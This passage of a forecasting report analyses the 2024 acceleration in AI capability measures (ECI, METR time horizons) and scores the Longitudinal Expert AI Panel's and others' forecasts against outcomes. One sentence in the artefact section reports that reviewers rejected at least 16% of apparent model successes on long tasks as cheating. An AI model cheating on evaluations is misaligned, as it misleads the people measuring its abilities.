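The near-zero correlations measure accuracy across all 38 questions, including those on hydrogen and bioweapons, so they do not rule out a link between accuracy on AI and forecasts of AI dates. As a group, the AI experts did better than the superforecasters on the four AI measures and also expected advanced AI sooner, with a median of 2046 against 2060. But that comparison has only two groups and perhaps one or two independent outcomes, far too few to establish a relationship.

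More frequent questions would help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for researchers, superforecasters and markets. These records would give useful weights only if the questions covered different causes of progress as well as many benchmarks, and if the forecasters disagreed on the answers.

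The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by a factor of 9, but if he has not, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 (0.99/0.91).

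## The 2024 acceleration in AI capability measures: telling a break from noise

During 2024, the best AI models began to improve about twice as fast as before on two broad measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. This is the best-documented trend break in AI so far, but its date and shape depend on which curve an analyst fits, and it may not extend far beyond coding and mathematics. Analysts can also use it to calculate what a forecaster would have gained or lost by hedging between the old trend and a faster one.

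### How the two measures work

Single benchmarks make poor trend data because models soon reach the top score. The ECI avoids this by putting 41 benchmarks on one scale, as Epoch AI explains. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. They then find the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. On a benchmark with α = 4, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and a model 0.55 units better scores 90%. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so a benchmark of that kind goes from half solved to nearly solved in a year.

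For the ECI, Epoch AI rescales these capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The fit does not use release dates, so the method does not build in a trend. But Epoch refits every score when new results arrive, which changes old scores. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the data up to December 2025, but a quarter of a point behind in the September 2026 data. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a November 2026 change that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates, but the break tests all came before it.

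*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) estimated that METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Analysts study the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns steady doubling into a straight line. METR later estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was about 129 days, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026).

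When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Growth of 14 points a year would therefore mean a doubling every 130 days, which fits METR's figure. But the two measures are not independent. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, so a break in one measure should usually appear in the other.

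### Two dates for one break

Epoch AI first looked for a break in the scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that had set a record. It tried 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet, and 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared error. The fitted scores rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

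Two segments always fit better than one line, so Epoch compared them using AIC and BIC, which penalize extra parameters. AIC fell from 48.8 to 43.6, which favoured the break by e^(5.2/2), or 13.5 to 1. BIC, which has a heavier penalty here, favoured it by 5.7 to 1. These ratios probably overstate the evidence somewhat, because searching thousands of dates gives more freedom to fit noise than adding one ordinary parameter. When Epoch resampled the data, the 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date from March 2023 to August 2024.

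That second interval ends just before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. In September 2026, Epoch AI described the same history with two lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models.

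| | Two joined segments | Two separate lines |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setting models used | December 2021 to December 2025 | March 2023 to June 2026 |
| Start of the faster trend | April 2024 | September 2024 |
| Slower rate, points a year | 8.3 | 6 |
| Faster rate, points a year | 15.5 | 14 |
| Jump between the trends | None allowed | 4.7 points |

The separate lines differ in both level and slope. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the other, which is about nine months of progress at the old pace. The two lines meet in early February 2024 if extended backwards. A fit whose segments must join cannot represent the jump, so it must start the faster segment months earlier to reach the reasoning models' level. The April date may therefore be partly due to requiring the segments to join.

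The scores also somewhat support an early break. The best non-reasoning score rose only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then 11.1 points in the following year, up to GPT-4.5. The figure of 6 points a year averages these two years, and progress in the second was nearly as fast as the reasoning trend. Something may have sped up progress in both kinds of model in early 2024. But GPT-4's score has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, so the small gain in the first year could also be due to measurement error.

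### Eight curves tested on later data

Growth might have sped up gradually rather than at a break, in which case there is no break date to estimate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

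The simplest curve was a single straight line. Two others allowed a break, either by giving reasoning and non-reasoning models separate lines or by letting the data choose one breakpoint. The remaining five accelerated smoothly. The fastest of them, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch tested how well each one forecast, using expanding-window cross-validation:

1. Fit the curve to all data up to a cut-off, initially June 2024 for the ECI and January 2024 for the time horizon.
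2. Forecast the results of the next six months and compute the root mean squared error.
3. Add one more observation to the fitting data and repeat.
4. Average the errors over all the cut-offs.

Epoch repeated the test with the data prepared in four ways. In one version, it interpolated between record-setting models, because more frequent releases can otherwise make progress look faster. The main conclusions did not change.

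Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and WeirdML showed none. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models forecast best. The line for reasoning models began with a jump and was two to three times as steep. Epoch then dropped single observations, or blocks of them, to test whether the separate lines still forecast best. For each measure, several smoothly accelerating curves came close enough to beat the separate lines in some of these trials, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate.

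The choice between these curves hardly affects a six-month forecast but matters greatly over several years. Suppose one curve rises 14 points a year, while another starts at the same rate but steadily accelerates, adding 4 points to its annual rate each year. After six months they differ by half a point, less than the uncertainty in one model's score. After two years they differ by 8 points, and after four years by 32. A good six-month record is therefore weak evidence about which curve to trust for 2030, and pooling several curves is safer than choosing the one with the best record.

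The winning curve also benefited from hindsight. Epoch chose the two categories after reasoning models were known to have pulled ahead, whereas a forecaster in mid-2024 had no reasoning models to fit. The three measures are also not independent tests, because the mathematics index shares several benchmarks with the ECI and one strong new model can set records on all three.

### What hedging would have cost

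A forecaster who wanted to predict on 12 September 2024 the record ECI score for 9 June 2026 would have started from o1-mini's 136.6. Over those 1.74 years, the old pace of 6 points a year would have raised the record to 147.0, the later pace of 14 to 160.9, and the midpoint of 10 to 154.0. The actual record, set by Claude Fable 5, was 162.5.

| Assumed growth, points a year | Forecast for June 2026 | Error against the actual 162.5 | Error if growth had stayed at 6 |
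|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 147.1 | −15.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 154.0 | −8.5 | +7.0 |
| 14 | 161.0 | −1.5 | +13.9 |

Hedging with the midpoint forecast would have removed nearly half of the old trend's error. Measured at the new pace, the old trend's forecast was 13 months behind, while the midpoint was seven months behind. If growth had not changed, the midpoint would have been 7 points too high.

Nobody could have chosen the slope of 14 in September 2024, because Epoch got it by fitting a line to the same models that the exercise forecasts. The last row therefore shows how much perfect knowledge of the new trend would have helped. Realistically, a forecaster could have used the old pace or guessed at a faster one. Even the old pace of 6 relies partly on hindsight, since the ECI did not yet exist and its scores for older models have since changed.

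Starting from o1-mini also helps all three forecasts, because its score already includes most of the jump. A forecast made in June 2024 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 would have reached only 141.8 at the old pace, 20.7 points too low. Restarting from the newest value corrects for a jump but not for a change in slope, as with economic series after a shift.

How likely must a speed-up be before the midpoint is worth using? Suppose the only two possible outcomes are 162.5 and 147.1. The midpoint's squared error is 71.5 in the first case and 48.4 in the second, while the old trend's is 237.4 and 0. The midpoint has the lower expected squared error if the probability of a speed-up is above

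48.4 / (48.4 + 237.4 − 71.5) = 23%.

If the faster pace is less likely, the forecast should change less. With a 10% chance of the faster pace, the average growth rate is 6.8 points a year, and the forecast rises only from 147.1 to 148.5. Mixing the two trends is then useful mainly for estimating the chance of very high scores. If each trend has a forecast error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the chance of a score above 160 is about 1 in 100,000 under the old trend alone and 6% under the mixture.

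Epoch's September 2026 forecast doesn't allow for another break in the trend. It refits the reasoning line to 500 resampled versions of the scores and averages the resulting distributions, which makes it a linear pool. Its 90% interval for a new record on 1 January 2027 runs from 166 to 176. All 500 fits are straight lines through the same period, so the interval covers only uncertainty about the slope and the scatter around the line. The pace may have risen again after October 2025.

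### A prior for breaks

Estimating the probability of a speed-up requires a base rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, from bridge spans to chess programs. For each data point, the researchers calculated how many years of progress at the previous rate had arrived at once. They called a jump large if it equalled at least 100 years of progress, and robust if it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

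AI Impacts found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. Such jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.001 per trend per year and made up 1.4% of new data points. It had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats these figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

The large discontinuities that AI Impacts studied are a poor guide to the 2024 break, which was much smaller. Its jump of nine months is far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. The study found no jump that large in the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet cut the error rate in 2012. A forecaster could accept a prior of 0.1% a year for an enormous leap and still think a doubling of the pace quite likely.

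AI Impacts did note four cases in which the rate of progress itself changed.

| Trend | Associated development | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum superconducting temperature | YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |
| Flight airspeed record | Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Land speed record | Jet-propelled vehicles | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
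| Book production in Western Europe | Printing press | Doubling in 104 years | Doubling in 43 years |

Four in 38 is about 11%, but this gives no usable yearly rate, because the histories ranged from a few years to many centuries and the researchers were not searching for slope changes. AI's own record is hardly more informative. If METR's series contains one change of slope in seven years, the best estimate is one in seven a year, but the 90% interval runs from 0.7% to 68% a year, assuming breaks arrive at random. A prior of about 10% a year for a doubling of the pace is compatible with both sources, but it is a judgement.

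Even the number of past breaks depends on the assumed curve. Between 1637 and 1876, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped at least ten years ahead of trend eleven times if the trend was linear or exponential, but never if it was hyperbolic.

### False alarms and misread signals

Ho and colleagues generated artificial models and benchmarks to test how soon their method could detect a break. They fitted two segments to the record-setting models and flagged a break if the second was steeper by more than a set factor. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models sped up. Detection took about four times as long when noise was four times the normal level as when it was half the normal level.

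The method detected accelerations quickly but often raised false alarms. When the artificial data contained no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations that need other evidence. On the real data, it placed a break in April 2024 and estimated a speed-up of 1.95 times, just under the threshold of 2, so it would not have flagged an acceleration.

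An alarm with a 38% false positive rate is weak evidence. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 2.6 (1/0.38). A prior of 10% would rise to 23%, the point at which the midpoint forecast starts to beat the old trend. It would rise to 44% with the lowest false positive rate, 14%, and to 17% with the highest. The economists' methods for monitoring breaks involve the same trade-off between speed and false alarms.

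In August 2025, after GPT-5's release and while the break was still recent, the forecaster ryan_greenblatt thought the year's faster growth might be a one-time bump from the model o3, followed by a return to roughly the historical rate. He expected the time horizon to double every 170 days over the next two years. He also cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

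This was a reasonable reading of the data. From o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the ECI record rose at 11.5 points a year, between the old pace and the one Epoch later estimated. But part of the apparent slowdown was measurement error. METR had put GPT-5's time horizon at about 138 minutes, then re-estimated it in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks and got 214 minutes (METR, 2026).

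By spring 2026 he had reversed his view. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised the probability to just under 30%, because several models in a row had exceeded his expectations and AI agents had completed software projects that would take people months or years. A pool that gave him extra weight for updating quickly would have moved the wrong way in 2025, then back within about seven months.

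### Could the acceleration be an artefact?

METR's revision also changed the trend. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while estimates for recent models rose.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
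| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR had no new estimates for the earliest models and reused the old ones, which helps explain why the first row did not change. Growth since 2024 was faster than the long-run trend with either set of tasks, so the revision did not create the acceleration, but it did affect its size. Changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, which a forecaster could easily mistake for faster AI progress.

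The top of the scale is the least reliable part. People had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR estimated the times for the rest. METR (2026) reported in February that models had nearly saturated the new tasks too. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating is another problem. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. If cheating became more common as models improved, uncorrected scores would exaggerate the speed-up.

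Developers might also train their models for widely watched benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested this by separating benchmarks that a leading developer had publicly reported from those that none had. Models looked 0.12 units better on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the difference was not statistically significant (average p-value of 0.22). With only 19 benchmarks, the test could have missed a moderate effect. It also measured the average gap, whereas targeting benchmarks creates a false acceleration only if the gap grows over time.

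The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection, that the distance between two ECI scores depends on modelling assumptions. It adds that people design benchmarks in response to the models they have, so a shared measurement artefact might explain the 2024 acceleration in both measures. Stretching the upper part of any scale makes steady progress look like acceleration, and one known flaw could have this effect. Ho and colleagues think they somewhat overestimate how hard the newest benchmarks are, because few models have done well on them, and a model that does well would then get too much credit.

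This objection is weaker for the time horizon, which is measured in hours of human work. A forecast of when AI will complete a 40-hour task does not depend on whether going from one hour to two is the same achievement as going from ten to twenty, and a faster doubling time brings the forecast date forward. When pooling forecasts, it is therefore safer to ask about concrete tasks or dates than about an abstract index.

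### Why the speed-up may be limited to coding and mathematics

The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics tasks. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes both well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have deliberately worked on them. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

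WeirdML also tests programming, but a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions, which would explain why a single straight line fitted best. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break could exist but be undetectable.

Greenblatt's experience fits the first explanation. In spring 2026, he estimated that the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about four times as long. On these tasks, an AI can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until it passes them, so single mistakes rarely matter. He thought judgement in less clear-cut cases was improving substantially more slowly.

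The weight on the faster trend should therefore depend on the question. It can be high for a forecast about well-specified programming tasks, where two measures and many users' experience agree. For legal advice or management, no comparable series covers the periods before and after the break, so a forecaster has to judge how closely the work resembles the tasks on which progress sped up, above all whether the AI can easily detect its own mistakes.

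## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: forecasts of 2025 and 2026 against outcomes

By mid-2025, AI capability had been growing faster for about a year, but forecasters could not tell whether this would last. That June, the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying several hundred of them in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and some of its questions now have answers. The panel's median forecasts of AI capability were mostly too low. Experts, superforecasters and the public all erred in the same direction, so giving one group more weight would have helped very little.

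### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three waves of the survey. The panel had 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. A new wave of five or six questions goes out roughly every month. For most quantities, each person gives 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts with written reasons, and can win prizes for accuracy.

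The experts who responded differed from the invited group. Of those who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and only 8% worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues therefore reweighted the answers to match the invited group and gave the four fields equal weight, which hardly changed the results.

One widely quoted result cannot be pooled with other forecasts. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the question had asked what share of panelists would choose that description in 2030, and the institute corrected its wording after readers pointed this out, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*. Someone who is 51% sure that 23% of panelists will choose it gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure, so the figure is not a probability of rapid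 progress.

### How much of the spread is disagreement

Murphy and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three percentiles and average the curves, producing a linear pool. Across all questions that allowed people to express uncertainty, 49% of the pool's variance came from individuals' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them.

For example, one question asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The experts' pooled forecast had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and 53% of its variance came from individual experts' uncertainty. A typical expert's own forecast therefore had a standard deviation of about 16 points, and the experts' means had a standard deviation of about 15 points. The median 25th and 75th percentiles across experts were 9% and 28%, while the middle half of the pooled forecast ran from 7% to 35%.

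Using only the experts' central estimates, or only one typical expert's range, leaves out about half of this variance. Even the full pool does not measure errors that the experts share.

### Medians and outcomes

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several sets of forecasts with outcomes up to October 2026. The table combines his figures with the Forecasting Research Institute's. FrontierMath is a set of research-style mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, only one of which had been solved when the panel answered.

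| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | similar to experts | 27% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | similar to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | below 23% | below 23% | 33% or 53%, around the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
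| Work hours assisted by AI, end of 2025 | about 4% for most panelists | – | – | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI plus Anthropic, end of 2026 | – | $90 billion | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | 10% | similar to experts | similar to experts | Apparent solution in September 2026 |

The short-range FrontierMath forecast was reasonably good, but the longer-range forecasts were much worse. The 2025 result was just inside a typical expert's middle range of 23% to 41%, though above the public's range of 20% to 35%. The 94% score in September 2026 was already above a typical expert's 75th percentile for the end of 2030. A beta distribution fitted to the typical percentiles for the end of 2027 puts the probability of a score that high at only about 1%.

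Some panelists had argued that the fastest progress on FrontierMath was over. The median expert expected the odds of solving a problem to grow 2.7-fold in the two years after 2025, but the odds grew about 23-fold in nine months.

Part of that jump may come from a change in the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If a third of those errors had made correct answers count as wrong, no model could have scored above about 86% on the old version. Even 86% would have been far above the experts' median for 2027.

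The programming result is much noisier. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed in December 2025. Todd gives 53% for the end of the year, and the two sources do not explain the difference. According to a comment on the institute's post, the set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with that score could have a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. Because the question counts the best score of any model, lucky results also raise the outcome. The forecast was still too low, but one score on 15 problems is not enough to tell by how much.

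### A wrong starting point for AI-assisted work

Panelists forecast that AI would assist about 4% of work hours by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. They may have underestimated progress again, but their forecast may also have been low because of the baseline in the survey, which was 2% for November 2024 and came from an early draft of an economics paper. A later draft put the baseline between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%.

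A forecast of 4% from a baseline of 2% implied that usage would double. From the corrected baseline, it rose by about 40%. The panelists' forecast of the level was therefore too low, but they may have expected too much growth. Doubling the corrected baseline would have given a forecast of 8.2%, which is too high. This row of the table is therefore only weak evidence that people underestimated how fast AI use would spread.

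### Mathematics: forecasts close to the old base rate

In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026.

The two earlier probabilities are almost what the historical rate alone implies. Mathematicians had solved one of the problems in the 25 years since the prize began. At that rate, counting from September 2025, the chance of another solution is about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. Many panelists with low forecasts cited that history, although it came almost entirely from a period when AI could not do research mathematics. Those with high forecasts often cited newer evidence, such as a January 2025 statement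 by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems.

Some panelists gave low forecasts because the prize rules require at least two years between publication of a solution and an award, which they thought made a positive answer by 2027 nearly impossible. Pooling these forecasts as judgements about AI's mathematical ability will produce an estimate that is too low, even if those panelists understood the technology perfectly.

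AI researchers had expected an even longer wait. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. That is 28 years after the apparent solution. By October 2026, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems, and ordinary mathematical work was changing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August.

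### Still on the old trend in spring 2026

The panel's time horizon forecasts show most clearly which trend it was using. When the question went out on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching the experts' median of 3.4 hours by the end of the year would take a doubling every 216 days, and the superforecasters' 3.5 hours would take one every 209 days. Both are close to the 210-day doubling time from before the break, although the faster trend had by then lasted at least 19 months.

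METR's 129-day doubling time for the period since 2023 would have given a forecast of 5.9 hours, and a rate halfway between the two trends would have given 4.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Even if the horizon then grew only at the old pace, it would reach 6.8 hours by the end of the year, about twice the experts' median forecast.

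The panel's long-run views also moved only a little. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 that asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Such a small change is not necessarily a mistake, because faster progress on benchmarks may be weak evidence about society in 2040, but this reason does not apply to the near-term forecasts.

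### Todd's scoring of the forecasters, including himself

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that experts did better but still underestimated it. The medians in the table support the conclusion about the public, but they give little evidence that experts did better than superforecasters. The two groups gave similar answers on mathematics, and superforecasters were slightly closer on the time horizon.

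Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and also scored his own forecasts. Of the five panel forecasts he discusses, he counts three as falling within his intervals and two as much too slow. He forecast 97% on FrontierMath for 2030, a level AI nearly reached four years early, and gave a 7% chance of a Millennium Prize solution by December 2027. His forecast of a six-hour 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was much better than the panel's.

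Todd blames many of his errors on hedging between two trends. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would continue, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the new trend and the old one. Progress then stayed on the new trend. Cotra made a similar compromise in January 2026 and also forecast too little progress. Hedging was still reasonable given what they knew, and it brought Todd closer to the outcomes than most of the panel.

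Todd's second mistake was to think about benchmark scores in percentage points. He writes that at low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. A forecaster who sees the first rise and expects another two points will make a forecast that is far too low. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards.

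He graded his own forecasts and chose which ones to include, so his scoring is not an independent test. Five forecasts are also a small selection, since the panel receives five or six questions a month. Forecasts that resolve early may make underestimates look more common than they are, because a benchmark score can pass a forecast years before the deadline, but a shortfall can be confirmed only at the deadline.

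The choice of sample matters most when judging company leaders' forecasts. Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that events they predicted within six months generally took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an online tracker of the most publicized predictions, counted only one of five settled predictions as correct by September 2026. The four failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code that year. The tracker counts a prediction as wrong if the event arrives late, while Todd estimates roughly how late it was. His measure is more useful for pooling because a forecaster's dates can be adjusted if they are consistently a year early.

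### Forecasters who expected faster progress

Two other sets of forecasts came from people who took very fast progress seriously. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might advance to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace in February 2026. They revised the figure to about 75% in July. At 65%, a development that the scenario places 12 months out would take about 18 months.

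Even this grade depends on how the predictions are pooled. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, but counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project's first published graph contained an error, so the grade for the time horizon ranged from 66% to 104% of the predicted pace, depending on which curve counted as the prediction.

The errors also varied by subject. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, *AI 2027* had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. But revenue grew faster than in the scenario. By September 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion, according to Todd, while the scenario had predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company.

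The second set comes from 421 people who took an online survey about AI progress in 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the actual outcomes.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
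| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These respondents were almost exactly right on FrontierMath, although they answered months before LEAP's experts, who were ten points too low. Within the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

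The revenue error came from extrapolating an out-of-date figure rather than from poor judgement about AI. Some respondents took that figure as the latest and multiplied it by two or three, as past growth suggested. Even tripling the correct figure, $6.4 billion, would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion, which is too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

### What forecasters did not underestimate

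Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd, who had expected the same, finds no such effect. This was easier to forecast than benchmark results, since it mostly required predicting that the economy would continue as before. The outcome does show that AI's abilities can break from their trend without causing a break in the economy's within two years.

Panelists had given reasons for such a delay. One argued that when AI speeds up some tasks, the remaining slow steps matter more, just as a large increase in shipping would make a bottleneck in the Suez Canal more costly. That argument is about how organizations work, so faster progress on FrontierMath is only weak evidence against it.

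The longer-term employment forecasts can't be checked yet. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected the number of US white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from a 4% fall to a 5% rise. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, a period that does not end until 2030.

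Forecasters can also overestimate how strongly society will react. Respondents to the online survey expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in 2025, but the share was about 0.6%.

### Would different weights have helped?

For FrontierMath at the end of 2025, the group medians ranged from 27% to 31%, so no weighted average with non-negative weights could have reached the actual score of 40.7%. For the end of 2027, the medians ranged from 38% to 55%, but more than a year before that date the score had already reached 94%. On the Millennium Prize question, reweighting the groups would have barely changed the combined forecast because they gave nearly the same probability. On LiveCodeBench Pro, even Todd's forecast of 23%, which he says was well above every group's average, was too low.

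Dividing the experts by field would not have helped either. *Introducing LEAP* reports statistically significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons between the four kinds of expert. That is 7.8%, not far above the 5% expected by chance.

Weights outside the usual range of 0 to 1 can fit the FrontierMath results in hindsight. Experts' forecasts were closer than the public's, so we can extrapolate past the experts by giving them a weight of 3.4 and the public a weight of −2.4. The combined forecast is then 41% for 2025 and 96% for 2027, both close to the results so far. But the same weights give 135% for 2030, which is impossible.

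The groups' median forecasts were too low for FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, AI-assisted work and revenue. If the outcomes were independent and each equally likely to land above or below the medians, all four would land above one time in 16. They are not independent, because better models raise benchmark scores and also attract users and revenue. If the four contain only as much information as two independent outcomes, the chance is one in four. That alone is weak evidence of a permanent bias toward low forecasts, though the AI results of the 2022 tournament also suggest one.

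Averaging forecasts that err in opposite directions would sometimes have helped. *AI 2027* predicted progress that was too fast on most measures and the panel predicted progress that was too slow, so their average could have been closer than either forecast. But averaging would not have removed the error where both forecasts missed in the same direction. *AI 2027* and the panel both underestimated revenue, and *AI 2027* and the online survey both overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores.

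Weighting individual panelists can change the combined forecast more than weighting groups can, because some panelists did expect fast progress. At least a quarter of the experts had central estimates of 70% or more on FrontierMath for the end of 2027, and 23% expected a score of at least 90% by 2030. A linear pool keeps these high forecasts in its upper tail, but the panel's median doesn't show them.

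Murphy and colleagues had accuracy scores from earlier studies for the public, and those scores correlated only weakly with the new forecasts, between −0.2 and 0.27. Past accuracy would therefore not have identified the optimists, at least among the public. On the Millennium Prize question, people with better records tended to give lower probabilities, so weighting by past accuracy would have lowered the pooled forecast slightly.

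## Prediction markets, asset prices and AI forecasters: how independent are they?

Panels of experts, superforecasters and the public have mostly underestimated AI progress, so a pool also needs forecasts whose errors differ from theirs. Prediction markets, bond prices and AI forecasting systems may help because they aren't surveys, but adding all of them can add much less information than their number suggests, because their sources overlap. Traders read surveys, community forecasters read market prices, and AI systems use both.

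### What a market price adds, and what distorts it

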